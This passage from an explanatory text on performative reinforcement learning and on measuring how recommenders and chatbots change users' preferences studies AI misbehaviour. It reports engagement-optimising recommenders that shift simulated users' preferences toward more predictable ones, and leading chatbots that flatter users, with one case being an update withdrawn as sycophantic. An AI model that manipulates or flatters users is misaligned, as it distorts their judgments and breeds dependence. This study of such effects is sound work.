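Agarwal and Brown's platform adjusts its menus to the user in every round. Many developers instead deploy a policy, collect data on how people respond, train a new policy on that data and deploy it in turn. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, model this with an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Let V(π′ | π) be the value of policy π′ in the environment that policy π creates. They distinguish two goals:

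- A policy π is performatively stable if it is the best policy in its own environment: V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every π′.
- It is performatively optimal if no other policy does better in the environment which that other policy would create: V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every π′.

Suppose a homework assistant can give hints or full answers. Students who are used to hints try each problem before they ask, while students who are used to full answers have stopped trying. A lesson is worth the following:

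| Students are used to | Value of hints | Value of full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | 6 | 8 |
| Full answers | 1 | 3 |

Giving full answers is stable because students who expect them get 3 from them and only 1 from hints. The optimal policy is to give hints, which are worth 6 once students have adapted to them, while full answers are worth only 3 once students have adapted to those. But hints aren't stable, because a developer who trained a new policy on data from students used to hints would see that full answers were worth 8 to them and would switch. The students would then adapt to full answers, the value of a lesson would fall to 3, and the developer would see no reason in the new data to switch back.

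Ordinary regret compares a policy with its alternatives using users who have adapted to that policy, so a stable policy has zero ordinary regret. Policy regret evaluates each alternative using users who have adapted to that alternative, so an optimal policy has zero policy regret. For the homework assistant, full answers have an ordinary regret of 0 per lesson and a policy regret of 3, while hints have an ordinary regret of 2 and a policy regret of 0. These figures exclude the lessons during which students are still adjusting.

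The names of regret measures in this literature can be misleading. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) defines a "performative regret" that is a form of ordinary regret, because it tests alternatives in the environment of the deployed policy. The "performative stability regret" in Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) differs from ordinary regret because it compares the system with a stable policy, scored in the environment that the stable policy would create. By that measure, hints have a regret of −3 because they do better than the stable policy.

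The gap between the two goals is smaller in Mandal and colleagues' example, which has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, a is worth 1/2 − εθ and b is worth 1/2 + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Choosing a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8, or 0.525 if ε is 0.2.

Neither stability nor optimality protects Bob. Suppose he has fully adapted to whatever the system does and his current preferences determine the reward. Doing nothing is stable because natural Bob prefers it, and feeding him conspiracy theories is stable because influenced Bob prefers that. The optimal policy is to influence him, since influenced Bob gives a reward of 100 and natural Bob gives only 10. A developer who started with inaction and only retrained on fresh data would leave him alone, but one who searched for the optimal policy would influence him.

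### Reaching stability

Low ordinary regret leads to a kind of stability under very weak conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Without assuming anything about how people respond, they prove that if an algorithm has ordinary regret R over T rounds, then choosing at random among the T models it deployed is stable to within R/T. For example, with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, no fixed alternative would have done better than this random choice by more than 0.001 per round on the data those models produced.

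The random choice matters because sometimes no single model is stable. Suppose a school helps a student only if the predicted chance of graduating is at most one half, and students graduate if and only if they get help. After a prediction of 0, the student graduates, and retraining raises the prediction to 1. The student then gets no help and fails, and retraining lowers the prediction to 0. Alternating between a prediction of exactly one half and one just above it is very nearly stable, because half of the students graduate and one half is therefore the best fixed prediction. It is also about as accurate as always predicting one half, which is performatively optimal. But half of the students fail under the alternating predictions, while all of them would get help and graduate if the prediction were always one half. As with the platform's revenue, an accuracy score doesn't reflect that difference.

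For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable policy if the environment changes only a little when the policy does and the system is penalized for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the theorem requires the penalty's weight to exceed about 2 million, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. Retraining may well converge with a weaker penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the approach to problems with far more states by describing each state and action with a short list of features.

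People rarely adapt all at once. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), each environment depends on the previous one as well as on the current policy. If the developer keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit, and the paper defines stability in that limit. Its assumptions make the limit independent of the starting environment, which excludes Ana's case because her conversion to sport is permanent.

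Data can also drift for outside reasons while people respond to the system. In Lee and Zrnic's model, a share α of the data drifts this way and is unaffected by the deployed model. Retraining can then work with a more responsive population. If α is always one half, the responsive part can be twice as sensitive as it could be if all the data responded. However, the bound on stability regret grows with the distance the stable model moves over time.

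### Reaching optimality

Until recently, algorithms for performative reinforcement learning aimed only at stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025) describe their method in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* as the first to reach an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy.

Their algorithm works without a model of how the environment reacts. It changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction, then measures the value of each version in the environment that version creates. It uses many such pairs to find which direction raises the value, and moves the policy a little that way. With the homework assistant, the developer would compare somewhat more hints with somewhat fewer, waiting each time for the students to adapt. These comparisons would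 show that hints are better in the long run, which retraining never shows.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, which excludes users whose tastes flip at a threshold. Every policy must reach every state with at least some minimum frequency. The objective must include a bonus for acting randomly, and this bonus must outweigh the effect of the environment's reactions. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus but may not be optimal for the reward alone. If the bonus is too small, the theorem guarantees only a policy that falls further short of the optimum the more strongly the environment reacts.

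To get within ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. An error of 0.1 requires about 10,000 evaluations before constants. Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation, where it reached higher values than retraining. Simulated evaluations are easy to run, but each evaluation with real students would require deploying a slightly different policy and waiting for their habits to settle.

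### What a narrower comparison leaves out

A comparator class that a system can match may exclude policies that would have been better for the user. Suppose Ana's service shows her two kinds of video each evening and she picks one. Her scores equal her tastes, which start at 0.8 for cooking, 0.5 for news and 0.2 for sport. If she becomes a sports fan, they change to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the service offered cooking and news every evening, she would never become a sports fan. She would pick cooking 62% of the time, and the average evening would be worth 0.685 by her original tastes.

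EIRD excludes those picks, because as a fan she would pick cooking from the same menu only 37.5% of the time. The best distribution that the service could produce under either set of tastes is 35.5% cooking, 52.4% news and 12.1% sport, which is worth 0.570 an evening by her first tastes. A service that matched this comparator over thirty evenings would have no regret, yet Ana would be 3.4 points worse off than with cooking and news. The comparator is weaker because it is limited to distributions that the service could also produce under tastes she need never have acquired.

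The restriction excludes good influence as well as bad. Someone who starts learning Spanish may skip every film without subtitles, and after a year of lessons may want only those. A service can't get a beginner to pick mostly unsubtitled films, so that pattern lies outside EIRD, as rabbit holes do. A service that never taught the learner anything could therefore have no regret when measured against EIRD. Scale-bounded preferences bring both kinds of pattern back into the comparison.

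There is still a good reason to judge an algorithm against a weaker comparator. The podcast app couldn't have known that science would become rewarding, so its regret of 1,060 is not evidence of a bad design. But a user loses just as much from a missed alternative whether or not any algorithm could have found it. An evaluator who wants to know how the user fared can calculate regret against the wider class afterwards, given a good enough model of how the user would have reacted. For Ana's month, the regret is 0 against EIRD and at least 3.4 against fixed menus, so neither figure means much unless the evaluator also names the comparator class.

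## Estimating how far a system has changed its users' preferences

Policy regret and several standards for judging a system depend on preferences that nobody can observe. Ana's video service records what she watched, but not how much she liked sport beforehand, or how much she would like it now if the service had shown her only cooking. Researchers estimate these preferences by fitting models to such records, or run randomized trials to see how people's answers and behaviour change.

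### Inferring preferences from choices

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate preference shifts from data recommenders already collect. At each step, the log contains the items offered (the slate) and the item the user picked. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, lists of numbers describe the user's preferences (u) and each item (x), and the item's value to the user is the inner product u·x.

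Getting from picks back to preferences requires a choice model, a rule that gives the chance of each pick for a user with given preferences. The 2022 paper uses a standard one, the conditional logit model:

P(pick x | slate, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × u·x).

The number β sets how reliably the user picks what they value most. Suppose a slate is half cooking and half sport, and Ana values cooking 0.5 more than sport. She picks cooking 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4.

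The method assumes the choice model is known, because picks alone can't distinguish a strong preference from a weaker one that the user follows more consistently. Ana would also pick cooking 88% of the time if she valued it 1 more than sport and β were 2. Two evaluators who assumed different values of β could therefore disagree by a factor of two, from the same log, about how much she prefers cooking, and they would then disagree about regret too.

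Carroll and colleagues don't assume that they know how preferences change. They train a neural network to estimate this from the logs. The network takes everything the user has seen and picked so far and gives a probability for each set of preferences the user might have at the next step. The choice model turns these into a prediction of the next pick:

P(next pick) = Σ_u P(next pick | u, next slate) × P(u | history).

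Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded picks, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's true preferences. But even with the right choice model, different estimates of a user's preferences can predict the same picks. Carroll and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their tests by having the network represent its estimates as a mixture of smooth humps.

### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

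A developer can use the trained model to estimate what a new recommender would do to people before releasing it:

1. Give the model a user's history, and get its probabilities for the user's next preferences.
2. Have the new recommender choose a slate.
3. Draw a pick at random, using the probabilities from the choice model.
4. Add the slate and the pick to the history, and repeat.

Many such runs give a range of preferences the user might have at any later step. The estimates become less reliable if the new recommender behaves very differently from the old ones, because the network must then predict from histories unlike any it was trained on. Training on logs from a variety of recommenders reduces this problem.

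This procedure starts with users as they are now, after the old recommender has influenced them. To score a comparator from the beginning, Carroll and colleagues train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later picks, and then simulate forward from that estimate. Logs don't show how a user would have behaved under the comparator, because each user lived through only one history. The researchers therefore train the forward model to reproduce what each user actually did, starting from the estimated initial preferences.

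The developer can simulate a baseline in the same way. A recommender always shows something, so the natural-shifts objective needs a substitute for inaction. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of someone who could see and take in all the available content, but they approximate this with a recommender that chooses slates at random. They treat a large departure from this baseline as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

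A random recommender has no incentive to change its users' preferences, but its catalogue can still change them. If a random service is equally likely to show cooking, news or sport each evening, Ana has about a 7% chance of getting, within thirty evenings, the five sport evenings in a row that make her a fan. If 70% of the service's videos are about sport, the chance is about 88%. With that second service as the baseline, a recommender that deliberately made her a fan would seem to have had little influence.

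### True and estimated scores

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because logs of real users don't show how those users would react to a new recommender or what their true preferences are. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see, a rule adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Their choices are more predictable near 80 degrees and most predictable near 270. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users toward those directions.

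The data consisted of 10,000 simulated trajectories, each ten steps long. The researchers used 7,500 to train the model of preference change and the rest to check it. They then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, some to maximise engagement over the whole run and others to look only one step ahead. The penalized versions also earned reward for how well the user's picks suited the user's initial preferences, and how well they suited the preferences the user would have had under the random recommender. All three parts had equal weight. These are the average scores over 1,000 runs, using the simulated users' true preferences:

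| Preferences used to score the picks | One step ahead, no penalty | Whole run, no penalty | One step ahead, penalized | Whole run, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimized over the whole run without a penalty scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial ones. It had moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. A recommender that looked only one step ahead had the same effect to a lesser degree.

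The penalized whole-run recommender scored about 30% lower by current preferences, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight drop, and over 6 points higher by initial ones. Whether it is better overall depends on how the three standards are weighted. It is better unless current preferences get more than about 73% of the weight, assuming the other two standards split the rest equally.

The gap between the first and last rows measures influence directly, because the two rows value the same picks by different preferences: those users actually had at each step and those they would have had under the baseline. The gap is 8.58 for the unpenalized whole-run recommender, 3.70 for the unpenalized one-step recommender, and 0.71 for the penalized whole-run recommender.

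A developer with real users would have to rely on the learned model for these figures. The developer might also use it for training, to avoid letting an untested recommender practise on people. The next table compares true scores with the learned model's estimates for four whole-run recommenders:

| Recommender | Current: true | Current: estimated | Initial: true | Initial: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
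| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 7.49 | 5.58 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 5.28 | 5.42 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 | −1.24 | −0.80 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.78 | 5.61 | 4.94 |

The estimates ranked the two recommenders in each pair correctly. The unpenalized one did better by current preferences, and the penalized one did better by initial preferences. But for the first pair, the estimated gap by current preferences was 0.16, while the true gap was 2.21. The model also greatly underestimated how much the first recommender had influenced its users, estimating the influence measure at 3.53 instead of 8.58.

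The estimates get the ranking wrong when recommenders are compared across the pairs. By true current preferences, the first recommender scores 7.49 and the last 5.48, but their estimated scores are 5.58 and 5.78. The learned model was accurate enough to identify which recommenders were shifting users' preferences the most, but not which had the highest engagement.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could gain by manipulating people, so their results can't show how common such settings are. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for example through people's beliefs about the world, and think a model might need far more data to capture these changes.

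In tests with a somewhat wrong choice model, the preference estimates stayed close to the best possible. Worse choice models also predicted users' picks less accurately, which a developer could detect by comparing the predictions with real logs. But a developer couldn't use this comparison to detect an error that leaves the predicted picks unchanged, such as doubling β while halving every preference.

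Errors can also arise when the service changes how it presents its items. Suppose Ana picks sport half the time, and then 73% of the time after the service moves it to the top of the screen. With β at 1, a choice model that ignores position would give an estimated rise of 1 in sport's value to her relative to cooking, though she may just have been picking whatever was on top.

### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

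A randomized trial can test, without a choice model, whether a system has changed its users' preferences. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which assign users at random to version A or version B of a product. Because the groups are alike on average, a difference in their behaviour shows that the version affects it. But the difference may include an immediate reaction to what is on the screen as well as a lasting change in the users. Hohnhold and O'Brien warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the effect seen during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect once users have adapted.

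*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test that changed a mail button on Microsoft's msn.com. Users clicked the button at first, and may have tried the one beside it to see whether the others still worked, but they stopped clicking once they had learned what had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying its users. An evaluator who looked only at the first few days might have mistaken the clicks for approval.

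Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated a change's immediate effect from its lasting effect on users. After the A/B test, both groups get the same version for a while. Any remaining difference between them must come from what they experienced during the test.

Suppose one group sees a few good ads for three months while another sees many poor ones. The first group clicks on 10% of its ads and the second on 6%. Both groups then see the few good ads, and the second group's click rate rises to 9%. So 3 points of the original 4-point gap were a reaction to the ads on the screen, and the other point was a change in the users.

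This method requires waiting until the trial is over. Google's researchers therefore also compared people who had been seeing version B for months with people who saw it for a single day. They drew a new one-day group every day from users who otherwise saw version A. Both groups saw version B that day but had different histories, so the researchers could track the lasting change as it developed. Across ten changes to Google's ad system, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

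These measurements overturned some decisions that would have looked right in short tests. Showing more ads may bring in more money during a short test, but users who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

The method detects a lasting change in behaviour, which may not reflect a change in what people want. Hohnhold and O'Brien found that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Users may have formed a belief about whether Google's ads were worth clicking and still wanted to buy the same things as before. Google would still have influenced their preference states, which include beliefs. But if the belief was accurate, an evaluator using idealized preferences would have no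 reason to object.

Google measured averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. The comparison can also be distorted if the most annoyed users in one group stop using the service, because those who remain will make the group seem more tolerant than it became. Google's tests tracked browsers through cookies, and Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether long-lived cookies might have biased the results. They thought this unlikely because such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicted the changes so well.

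### Turning a feed on and off

Political attitudes are closer to what worries critics of recommenders. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment on the social network X that tested the effects of switching the platform's feed algorithm on or off. About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, while the rest used a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

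| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

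Each figure compares people who switched feeds with similar people who did not. Positive numbers mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin answers. All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were.

The researchers asked about party allegiance and feelings toward the two parties before and after the experiment, and neither switch had a detectable effect on these answers. They asked about the attitudes in the table only at the end. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the survey can't show how much those attitudes changed in any one person.

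Switching off the algorithm may have had no effect because it had already changed which accounts people followed. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Among users who started on a chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues compared those who were given the algorithm with those who were not, using the posts each group saw, or would have seen, on a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of those given the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Like Google's test, this comparison holds the feed setting constant to measure the effects of people's different histories.

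An evaluator who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no influence on political attitudes. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched it off and found no effect on those attitudes. The algorithm may have helped choose the accounts in a long-time user's chronological feed, so that feed is a poor no-system baseline.

However, the two halves of the experiment involved different people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but this doesn't rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence in some way the survey didn't measure.

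The attitudes in the table also reflect both preferences and beliefs. Someone might give crime a higher priority because they care about it more or because they now think there is more of it. Engagement, which a platform might take as approval, rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on, but their reported well-being didn't change significantly. A score based on engagement would have been higher with the algorithm on, and it wouldn't have measured the change in political attitudes.

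### Flattering assistants

A chatbot can influence someone's judgment in a single conversation, and the person may like it more as a result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

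In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disapprove. Afterwards, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

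These results cover three things that an evaluator should keep apart. People's view that they were in the right is a belief about the conflict. Their willingness to apologise is closer to a preference, but it can change just because the belief has changed. Someone who no longer thinks they did anything wrong has less reason to apologise, even if they care about the other person as much as before. The higher ratings for the chatbot show only that people approved of it more.

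People's approval of an answer doesn't indicate how much it influences them. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgments just as much.

Since every participant talked to one of the two kinds of chatbot, the experiment can't show which kind changed people's minds more. The average self-rating was about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. Criticism could account for the whole difference, if people would have rated themselves 5.2 without a conversation, or flattery could, if they would have rated themselves 4.2. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

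The results are a warning to developers who choose between versions of a chatbot by asking which one users prefer. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after which a BBC headline cited by Cheng and colleagues described it as "dangerously" sycophantic. A test of user satisfaction could easily favour such an update, since people in the experiments preferred the flattering chatbot. But we can't tell from the withdrawal whether the update changed what anyone wanted or believed. To find out, testers would need to ask people about their own lives and plans, and compare users of the update with people who hadn't used it.

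### Persuasive assistants

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a change within each person. In its first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. Comparing the groups removes any change that comes merely from answering the question twice or chatting with an AI.

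The AI systems moved people about 13 points further toward the policy than the control conversation did. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI systems were more persuasive largely because they could provide more information faster.

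That explanation suggests that many people changed their beliefs and not their basic preferences. A tenant who wants cheaper housing might come to support rent control after reading that it lowers rents, then drop that support after reading that it discourages building. The tenant would want cheaper housing throughout. An evaluator using idealized preferences would also need to know whether the claims were true, because false statistics could shift opinions as much as good evidence.

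Some people may also say they agree just to be polite. Another of the studies provides a partial check on this by measuring real donations to the charity Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. Compared with a rating, a donation is better evidence that the conversation affected what someone was willing to do, but one donation doesn't show whether they will care more about the charity next month. The second rating in the policy studies likewise came straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a change lasts.

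The AI systems in these studies were instructed to persuade, so the results show how far an assistant could shift its users' attitudes but don't measure how far ordinary assistants shift them in everyday use.

### Errors that reverse a ranking

An evaluator can often rank two policies correctly even when both estimates are wrong. If a survey makes everyone seem two points happier than they are, the policy with the happier users still scores higher. The ranking reverses only if the errors favour the worse policy by more than the true gap. In the 2022 simulation, when scoring by current preferences, the learned model underestimated the unpenalized recommender by 1.91 and overestimated the penalized one by 0.14. These errors narrowed the true gap of 2.21 by 2.05, so the model still ranked the unpenalized recommender higher.

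Each design is vulnerable to different errors of this kind:

| Design | What it can identify | Error that could reverse a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to logs | Likely preferences under an untested policy, if the choice model is right | Treating the effect of one policy's layout as a change in taste |
| Random-recommender baseline | Differences from a random feed | A catalogue that pushes users the same way as one of the policies |
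| Outcomes during an A/B test | Immediate reactions combined with any lasting change so far | Novelty that makes one version look better at first |
| Same treatment for both groups afterwards | The average lasting effect of what users experienced earlier | More dissatisfied users leaving one group than the other |
| Switching off a system people already use | The part of its influence that ends when the system does | Counting influence that persists as no influence |
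| Two chatbots with no neutral group | Differences between the chatbots' effects | Assuming that the chatbot people prefer influenced them less |
| Ratings before and after one conversation, with a control group | The immediate change in stated attitudes | Effects that fade faster for one assistant than for another |

Measuring attitudes only on the day of the conversation can misjudge an assistant's lasting influence. Suppose one assistant shifts its users' attitudes by 13 points, of which 3 remain a month later, while another shifts them by 8 points, of which 6 remain. The same-day measurement would rank the first assistant as more influential, even though the second has twice the effect a month later.

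A single trial could avoid several of these errors. Researchers could ask people what they want, what they believe and how confident they are, then randomly assign them to one of two assistants or to none. They could repeat the questions right after the trial and again after everyone had spent a month with the same assistant, and ask separately how much people liked the one they had used. They would also need to follow up with people who dropped out. The group without an assistant would provide the missing baseline, and the later survey would show which changes had lasted.

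Such a trial can cover only a few policies, and researchers shouldn't test one that they expect to harm people. For other policies, an evaluator still needs a model like that of Carroll and colleagues. Data from randomized trials could improve the model, because comparing how similar people respond to different policies helps separate a recommender's influence from that of outside events, such as a World Cup.
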